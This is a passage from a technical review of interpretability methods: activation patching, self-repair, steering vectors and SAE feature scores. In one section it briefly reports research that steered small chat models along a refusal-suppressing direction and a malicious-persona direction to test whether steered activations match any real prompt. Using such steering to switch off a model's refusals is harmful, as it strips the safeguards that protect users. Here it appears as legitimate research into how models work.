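| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the one on (0, 0, 1, 0) works only through u₃, which no natural example activates. The outputs alone do not show this.

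To show how such a change can stay dormant, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score is raised by both a new context value and the active u₃. The changed vector (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) still gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives class C when it is above 0.75. No natural example gives class C until the context value is above 1. An experiment run only with context values below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

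Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the DAS training loss. For each patch, they average natural activation vectors that already have the intended combination of variable values. They call this average h_CL and penalize the patched vector ĥ for differing from it:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The full loss is L_DAS + ε · L_CL, where ε sets the weight of the new term. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the patched vectors closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy.

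Grant and colleagues also trained directions with a modified version of this term alone, on synthetic data with ten classes. The distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary DAS loss, and accuracy was above 99% with both. The new directions also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

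These results are encouraging, but the evidence on transfer comes only from small synthetic networks. The term also penalizes harmless departures along with harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Averaging is also risky. In the example with three units, the average of the two class A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network would not assign it to class A.

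### When later components compensate

Researchers use the term self-repair for when later components compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when everything else stays the same. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit when the rest of the model can respond.

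For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation could also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, can't explain them because the model was trained without it.

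Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when they ablated single attention heads on general text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

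Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so everything that remains is scaled up. If S′ is the value after the ablation and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

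Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider this figure rough.

Other self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the ablated one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. That drop is a fair measure of the head's net effect on ordinary text. Ablation is more misleading when removing the head activates a backup component that contributes nothing in a normal run.

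Ablating a component completely can't separate these two explanations, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed components gradually. They gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the model's verdict. They then moved these neurons from their value on a statement (λ = 1) to their value on its opposite (λ = −1) and measured the contribution of later components. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

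contribution = a + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the component contributes −1 in a normal run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 after a full reversal. It looks like a backup that came to the rescue, but it followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found reliable slopes for 68, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

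They conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. The evidence supports this for many components, but they chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 didn't fit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also points to several mechanisms. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, extra contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and weaker suppression and normalization accounted for the rest.

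### Which checks to run

Researchers should search for a learned direction in the residual stream where possible. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so an earlier signal at the same token position can't bypass a patch there. If the direction has to be inside an MLP layer, they should separate its connected and disconnected parts, scale the connected part to unit length and patch it alone. They can also patch the whole layer for comparison. A single direction with a much larger effect than its layer is suspicious, but a small excess is not, since the faithful direction in GPT-2 had a slightly larger effect than the whole residual stream.

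A stricter control is to repeat the search with random weights in the layer. If the search still finds an equally effective direction, the original result provides little evidence about what the layer has learned.

The most convincing check is to find the components that write and read the feature. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads from one name to the other. They didn't use the model's final answers, so the calculation is fairly independent of DAS. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS learned, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the heads known to signal name order write to the learned direction. There is no comparable evidence for the MLP direction.

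To check whether an effect depends on leaving the natural distribution, Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural activation vectors closest to the patched one, using only inputs of the class that the patch should produce. The researcher uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, projects the patched vector onto those directions, and runs the model again. If the output stays the same, the departure probably doesn't undermine a claim about the output. If the effect disappears, it may have depended on a hidden pathway, though the projected vector can itself be unnatural, like the class A average above. Listing the later units that are active only after the patch would help determine whether a hidden pathway was involved. Researchers should also repeat the intervention in other contexts, since dormant changes may appear only there.

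When ablating a feature has little effect, the researcher should measure the feature's direct effect before concluding that the feature is irrelevant. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalization factor at its original value, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change it most. For one head in a small model, zero ablation scaled up the remaining logits on every token they examined. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text did so on about 91% of tokens.

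In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for components that compensate for a removed one. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the component under study, and rank candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. In GPT-2's name task, removing the three main name-copying heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. When the eight known backup heads were also removed, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from the individual ablations.

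The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the ranking then found the backups no better than chance. So the backups' effects grew specifically in response to losing the name-copying heads, not to damage in general. A small effect is much better evidence that the model doesn't need the feature if it persists after this kind of search.

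## Testing whether any input produces the state that steering creates

Comparing a steered activation vector with its natural neighbours can show that it is unusual, but those neighbours come from a sample of texts. A prompt outside the sample might still produce exactly that vector, and steering would then only be an easier way to reach a state that text can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no such prompt exists.

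### Why no prompt gives exactly the same vector

The argument has three steps:

1. Prompts are countable. Each one is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so in principle someone could list them all. At a given layer and position, each prompt gives one activation vector. The space of possible vectors is continuous, so these points leave nearly all of it empty.
2. Distinct prompts almost surely give distinct vectors, so each occupied point belongs to a single prompt.
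3. Adding a steering vector almost surely misses every occupied point.

Suppose a model accepts only four prompts, which produce activations of 0.31, 0.87, 1.42 and 2.05. Shifting the first prompt's activation produces another prompt's activation only if the shift is exactly 0.56, 1.11 or 1.74. A shift drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being one of these values.

In a real model, researchers calculate the steering vector from the model's own activations, so the proof relies on the randomness of the model's initial weights instead of the vector's. The squared distance between two activation vectors is a function of those weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough to make this function "real-analytic", which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability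 0 of falling in. For example, θ² − θ is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 1. To prove that two vectors almost surely differ, it is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which they do.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this method to prove step 2 and shows that training by gradient descent preserves the result. The paper also compares about 5 billion pairs of prompts and finds no two prompts with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

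Mishra and colleagues apply the method to the distance between a steered vector and a prompt's vector. Their theorems cover random steering vectors and the widely used difference between the mean activations of two sets of texts. A researcher could choose a steering vector that makes the steered vector match another prompt's vector at one position, but the two runs would then almost surely differ at the next.

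The theorems need several assumptions:

- The model's activation functions are real-analytic, as GELU is.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- For a difference of means, each set has at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no position has the same token in every prompt of a set.
- Activations are exact real numbers.

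Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets of prompts meet the conditions on length and tokens, but chat prompts usually don't, because they share opening and closing markers. This gap looks fixable, since a final token shared by both sets cancels when one set's average is subtracted from the other's. The last assumption is false on any computer. The theorems don't cover models that store numbers at low precision, although a 4-bit version of one model gave similar experimental results.

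### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues steered chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B along two directions, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

They searched for matching prompts using SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one produces the observed vector. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position.

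SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. No text precedes the first token, so the only natural activations at that position are those of the single tokens in the vocabulary, and SipIt searched them all. No prompt can therefore match the steered activations from the first position onward. A longer prompt might still produce a match at the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token.

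Mishra and colleagues also took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. The resulting prompt was usually the original one, and the model responded to it as if nobody had steered it. They describe the steered activations as remaining close to the original ones, but the nearest vector can still be far away. Let r be the original token's vector, r′ another token's vector and v the steering shift. The steered vector r + v is closer to r′ than to r only if

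v · (r′ − r) > ½‖r′ − r‖².

A shift at right angles to r′ − r never meets this condition, however large it is. For example, if r = (0, 0), r′ = (1, 0) and v = (0, 50), the steered vector is 50 from r and 50.01 from r′. The result therefore suggests that the steering directions have little to do with which token is present, but it is poor evidence that the steered state is close to any natural one.

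SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts for the refusal direction. They put between 1 and 64 example questions, each with a steered answer, before the test question. In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as they added examples. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly.

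They conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour by different means. This is plausible, but a long prefix also changes activations for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as position and topic. A prefix of unrelated exchanges of the same length would be a useful control. Measuring how far the examples moved the activations along the steering direction would also help.

In another test, which is easier to interpret, they showed the Llama model a steered response and told it to copy the text, which it did word for word. Its activations on that text still didn't match those from the steered run, so two runs can produce the same text with different activations.

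### What exact equality leaves out

Almost any change to an activation vector prevents an exact match. In the example with four prompts, shifting the first value by 0.000001, 0.5 or 10 gives a result that matches no prompt, and the theorem applies equally to all three shifts. But the shift of 0.5 gives 0.81, which is only 0.06 from a natural value, while the shift of 10 gives 10.31, which is 8.26 from the nearest one.

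Even an unsteered run can fail to match exactly, because a model's activations change slightly when it processes prompts in batches. Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted approximate matches in their own search. The theorem therefore doesn't measure how unnatural a steered state is, and it doesn't imply that no prompt produces the same output. The more important questions are whether the steered state is close to a natural one and whether the two affect the rest of the model in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

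Like the harmless departures that Grant and colleagues describe, a steered state can differ from a natural one and still have exactly the same effect on a later component. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare adding a token to the prompt with steering a token that is already there. An attention head's output is a weighted average of the values it reads from the tokens. Suppose the other tokens have a total weight of 2 and an average value of 1, the last token has weight 1 and value 0, and an added token would have weight 1 and value 4. With the added token, the output is

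(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 1.5.

Without it, a researcher can steer the last token so that its weight and value are both 2. The output is then (2 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 4, which is also 1.5. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists whenever some change to the token affects how much attention it receives without affecting the value it passes on.

Their proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't show that steering can imitate a prompt throughout a model. A steering vector that works for one position that reads the token may fail for another, although the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the set of cases that match.

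Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured closeness directly. They recorded how an instruction changed a model's activations on a fixed response, and how steering changed them on the same response. Their error measure is

‖change from prompting − change from steering‖ / ‖change from prompting‖.

A score of 0 means steering reproduces the prompted state, and 1 means it does no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it took the activations further from the prompted state than no steering would have. In later layers the score fell below 1. A possible explanation is that later layers pull disturbed activations back toward natural regions, and that steering works by moving activations from one region into another, as *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*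 (2026) proposes.

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's changes to activations at every layer, with a different strength for each token. From layer 10 onward, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from paraphrases of the instruction were. By that standard, some steered states are quite natural, even though the theorem implies that no prompt produces them exactly.

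### The same answer from a different computation

A steered state may produce the right answer without giving later layers the information they would normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this on a task where the correct consequence of an edit is known.

The model reads a series of moves and writes the state after each one. A state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. One version of the task uses the quaternion group, whose elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. The visible part corresponds to the letter (or 1) and the hidden bit to the sign. A move multiplies the state from the left. Starting from 1, the move j followed by i gives i · j = k, while i followed by j gives j · i = −k.

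Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the task. They then changed the hidden bit in the activation vector at the current state's token without changing the text. Suppose the written state is k and the edit changes the internal state to −k. If the model computes from the edited state, the move i should give i · (−k) = j, with a plus sign, and the move j should give j · (−k) = −i, with a minus sign. An edit that only pushed the model toward "plus" would produce the wrong sign for the move j.

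The model's next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases with the quaternion group and 91% with another group of eight elements. With edits of the same rank in random directions, it matched in about 2%. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the prediction usually changed as the rule required. They also inserted the activation from a real example whose own next state conflicted with the rule. With the quaternion group, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the example's continuation in 20%. This is strong evidence that the edit supplied a state and not just an answer. The edit worked only in models that had learned to write out the intermediate states, so the result may not apply to models without that training.

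They then steered the quaternion model with a function vector, which is made from the average outputs of the attention heads that most help with a task. The vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, a success rate similar to the hidden-bit edit's. But its change to the activations was 2.19 times as large as the edit's, and only 6% to 13% of that change's squared length lay in the directions the edit used.

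The next experiment tested whether function vectors recreate a state that a prompt naturally produces, using two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to convert verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples before the question. A shuffled version gave the examples wrong answers, which hid the task. If steering on the shuffled prompt recreates the state from the correct prompt, patching in that state should also work, and so should a steering vector no longer than the difference between the two prompts' states.

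All the interventions in this table acted on the final token of the shuffled prompt. Each score is the average gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, as a share of the gain from patching every remaining layer.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations patched at every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation patched at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
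| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for a different task, at the usual size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction at the usual size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vectors worked only when they were about 77 times as large as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, a vector meant for another task worked at least as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the right task. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the vector hadn't by then set off a process that could continue without it.

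These results show that steering can succeed without restoring the natural activation at the layer where it acts, but they don't rule out a natural state for the task that steering could reproduce. The single-layer patch changed the activation only at the last token, so the examples before it still had wrong answers, and the model may represent the task at other positions.

The choice of layer may also exaggerate the mismatch. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but built them from attention heads in layer 13 or later. The natural difference at layers 7 and 8 can't include the output of those heads, so a comparison at the later layers might have given smaller ratios. They tested one task and one layer per model and chose both because steering worked well there, so the size of the mismatch for other tasks and layers is unknown.

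### Keeping steering within the range that inputs reach

A researcher who wants evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour should first measure the feature's maximum value on real text, because steering experiments often exceed it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that interesting results typically required setting features to values outside the range observed in the SAE's training data. The experiments usually set features between −10 and 10 times their observed maximum, and the model tended to produce nonsense at about 100 times the maximum.

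The observed maximum also depends on the corpus. *AxBench* (2025) sets steering strengths as multiples of a feature's highest value on Neuronpedia, whose samples can be small. A value of 1.5 times that maximum might be impossible for any text to reach, or it might only need a phrase that the sample lacks. Input optimization can help to tell these apart. The test has four steps:

1. Record the feature's values in a large corpus, then run EPO several times and keep only the fluent prompts. Report the highest value from each source separately.
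2. Choose pairs of ordinary texts that differ in the property of interest, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Note the feature's value on each.
3. Set the feature on the English sentence to its value on the French one, at the same layer and a corresponding position. For an SAE feature, run the encoder again afterwards to check the value that it now computes.
4. Compare the resulting change in output with the change from using the French sentence itself.

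The researcher should choose the steering strength before looking at the output. Suppose that switching from the English sentence to the French one raises a feature's value from 1 to 6 and the logit difference for "oui" by 3. Setting the feature to 6 on the English sentence raises the logit difference by 1.2, or 40% of the full effect. If setting it to 30 gives the full increase of 3, a researcher who adjusted the strength until the outputs matched would report perfect agreement, even though the feature was at five times its value on the French sentence.

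Even when the feature's value is within range, the whole activation vector may not be natural. For example, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, in simple sums about days of the week, moving activations in a straight line from one answer to another produced less natural outputs than moving them along the curved surface on which the model's activations lie.

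Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a strength that takes the whole vector into account. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and reduce them to their main directions of variation. They then use the largest strength α that satisfies

d(h + αv) ≤ ε,

where d is the distance from the average of those activations, measured relative to how much they vary in each direction, and ε is a limit that 95% of them meet. For example, suppose the natural activations have an average of (5, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that ε² = 6. Steering (1, 2) along (1, 0) then requires

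(α − 4)² + (2/2)² ≤ 6,

so α can be at most about 6.2. If no strength satisfies the limit, the method uses the one that comes closest. In a test of a causal claim, it would be better to report that steering couldn't reach the natural range.

Reducing the activations to their main directions tends to discard dormant directions, because they hardly vary on ordinary text. The distance can then miss the kind of departure that Grant and colleagues call pernicious, so the researcher should also measure the distance in the discarded directions.

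If steering within range has little effect, the feature may be unimportant, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position. Patching in the whole activation vector from the French sentence at the same layer and position can distinguish these cases. If the full patch also does almost nothing, as in Shih and colleagues' language tasks, the weak steering result is not evidence about whether the feature matters. If the full patch reproduces most of the change but the feature alone does not, the rest of the effect probably depends on other features.

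## Features that detect without acting, or act without a matching trigger

Many features pass only some of the tests described so far. Some respond clearly to a property of the input, but ablating them has little effect. Steering others changes the output, but nobody has found a text that activates them and matches the effect. Researchers studying image classifiers found the first pattern several years before SAEs became common.

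### Selectivity and ablation in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared what units respond to with what happens when they are gone. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated

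selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then set each unit to zero on the test images and measured how much the network's performance dropped. If selective units contributed most to performance, removing them should have caused the largest drops. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to hurt performance less than removing an unselective one. The early layers accounted for nearly all of this negative correlation, and the later layers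 showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts how well a unit distinguishes several classes.

They warned that looking for a unit's optimal input may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they measured only selectivity for whole classes, and acknowledged that their results might not apply to units that detect features shared by several classes. For example, a unit that responds to wheels in cars, trucks and bicycles may have low class selectivity even if it detects wheels very well.

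Ablating one unit at a time can also understate a unit's importance when other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this objection themselves in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who found the same weak relationship when they removed single units, but found signs that selective units were useful when they removed many units cumulatively. Self-repair by later components can also hide a unit's importance.

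Another objection is that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point drop on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

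The bed unit was not unusual. When Zhou and colleagues removed units from the network's last convolutional layer one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance alone would make the largest of 365 drops look somewhat impressive, because each class had only 200 test images. However, the classes that lost accuracy usually matched the images that activated the unit. Removing a waterfall unit, for example, mainly hurt accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

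Ablating more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. The two studies are compatible because selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's general importance but a reasonable guide to its importance for a few classes. Similarly, average loss over a corpus is a poor measure of a language model feature that is supposed to affect one word.

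### Training networks without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it learned to work with. To find out whether networks need selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity during training. They minimized

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity),

so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity to 40% of its normal level without affecting test accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of only about 2%. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity made every network worse.

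Training might have moved the selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations, and the penalty had also reduced selectivity in the ones they found.

These results show that a network can learn the task without selective units. But a network trained with the penalty may solve the task differently from an ordinary network, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. Finding out what a particular model uses still requires intervening on that model.

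Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why selective units appear if networks can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network, though not to zero, but stayed high in the last part.

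Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network from the start of training made the network considerably less accurate. When the penalty began after the first epoch, the network did almost as well as a normal one. In the finished network, removing the most selective channels from the early and middle parts did less damage than removing random channels, but in the last part it did more.

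Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units are left over from early training, when they were useful. This would explain how a trained network can contain a clear detector that contributes little to the network's output. They tested this mainly on one architecture and one dataset, and they don't know why the first epoch matters so much.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) list three assumptions that pictures of a unit's preferred input encourage: that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. The ablation and training experiments cast doubt on the last two.

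To illustrate the assumption about typical inputs, they use an example they credit to Huszár, in which a unit responds to random noise. Optimizing an input for this unit may produce a plain gray square, because that is the single most probable image if each pixel varies randomly around gray. But no actual noise image looks like that. With 10,000 pixels that each have a standard deviation of 1, a typical noise image lies at a distance of about 100 from plain gray.

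### Input and output scores for SAE features

Arad and colleagues brought the comparison between detecting and acting to SAE features in language models. They first give every feature a list of 20 tokens, using a method called the logit lens. A language model computes its logits by normalizing the final activation vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens does the same to a feature's decoder vector dᵢ:

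token scores = U · norm(dᵢ).

The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote most if its decoder vector went straight to the output.

The input score measures how often the feature fires on those same tokens. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences from Neuronpedia in which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest value in each. The score is

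S_in = (number of these tokens that are on the feature's list) / (number of these tokens).

If 37 of 45 tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.82.

The output score measures whether steering the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raised the feature's value by ten times the largest value that any SAE feature had there. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

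P = (1 − r/V) · p,

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Steering raises the best listed token to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8, so P is almost exactly 0.8. Without steering, the best listed token has rank 500 and a probability of 0.0001, so P is about 0.0001. The output score is therefore 0.8. The rank makes little difference in practice, since even a token at rank 1,000 keeps 99% of its probability in this formula.

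The sample consisted of 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features respectively. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. This pattern reversed in the last third of the layers. Features in the layers between typically scored low on both. Overall, features rarely had high values for both scores.

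The feature that fires on "primary" is in layer 8, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that makes the model write about hair is in layer 22, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the intervention on this second feature was at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a much higher strength it only repeated "hair".

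A feature can detect something and still have an input score of 0, because the score measures only whether the feature fires on the words it seems to promote. The model is predicting the next token, so a feature that promotes "hair" may well be most active on the word before it, such as "curly". The score would count every such case as a failure. A feature that responds reliably to French text but promotes no particular word would also score close to 0.

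Features that score high on both measures can be misleading too. One in layer 18 fires on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering it made the model repeat "lenses", a word further down the list. Arad and colleagues found that features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often occur alongside their top token, whatever their output score. They measured this with pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. A researcher who named such a feature after the word that activates it would get its effect slightly wrong.

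### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score could identify features that are good for steering. They steered each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many of its listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Filtering by output score also helped among features from the later layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain.

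This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. The result mostly shows that a feature's effect on one prompt predicts its effect on others.

AxBench is a more independent test because its language-model judge rates the steered text without using the feature's token list. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their scores, out of a maximum of 2, with those from the original AxBench study. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

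| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original study | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original study | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original study | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original study | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement from filtering as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered features with the original study's scores. Filtered features scored about 1.9 times as high as those in their own unfiltered run in layer 20, and about 1.2 times as high in layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than the original study's because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable.

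The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the threshold, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover every concept. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving out concepts that SAE features steer poorly. Using the output score to discard features that are unlikely to steer well takes little compute, but these results don't show that it finds a good feature for every concept.

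Jørgensen and Hansen give another reason for caution about the output score. They looked for features whose activity matched the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1, which combines precision (how many of the predicted posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature finds):

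F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall).

Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball" and a feature picks out 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the formula to penalize false positives much more heavily. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, required an output score of at least 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

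On several of the 11 forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but less well than prompting. Performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, so features selected mainly for detecting a topic also steered well toward it. Better labels can't fully explain this, because the selected features also beat random ones when both groups kept their old Neuronpedia labels.

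The two studies measured detection differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that input and output features rarely overlap. A feature gets a high input score by firing on one particular word, but a high F1 by staying active throughout posts on a topic and inactive elsewhere. Information about the topic helps predict many later words. Calculating both measures for the same features would help test this explanation.

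Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a feature's label. It is better evidence than activations alone, because the same concept describes both what activates the feature and what it promotes. But they chose each feature's strength for its effect on the ratings, so the match doesn't establish that the feature carries information about baseball to the output when the model isn't being steered.

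### What the logit lens misses

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores depend on the list of tokens from the logit lens, which leaves out the effects of later layers. Suppose the activation vector has two entries and the row of U for "oui" is (0, 1). A feature with the decoder vector (1, 0) gets a token score of 0 for "oui". But if a later layer adds twice the first entry to the second, the vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 2), and the feature raises the logit of "oui" by 2. The output score could miss this effect too, because it covers only tokens that are already on the list.

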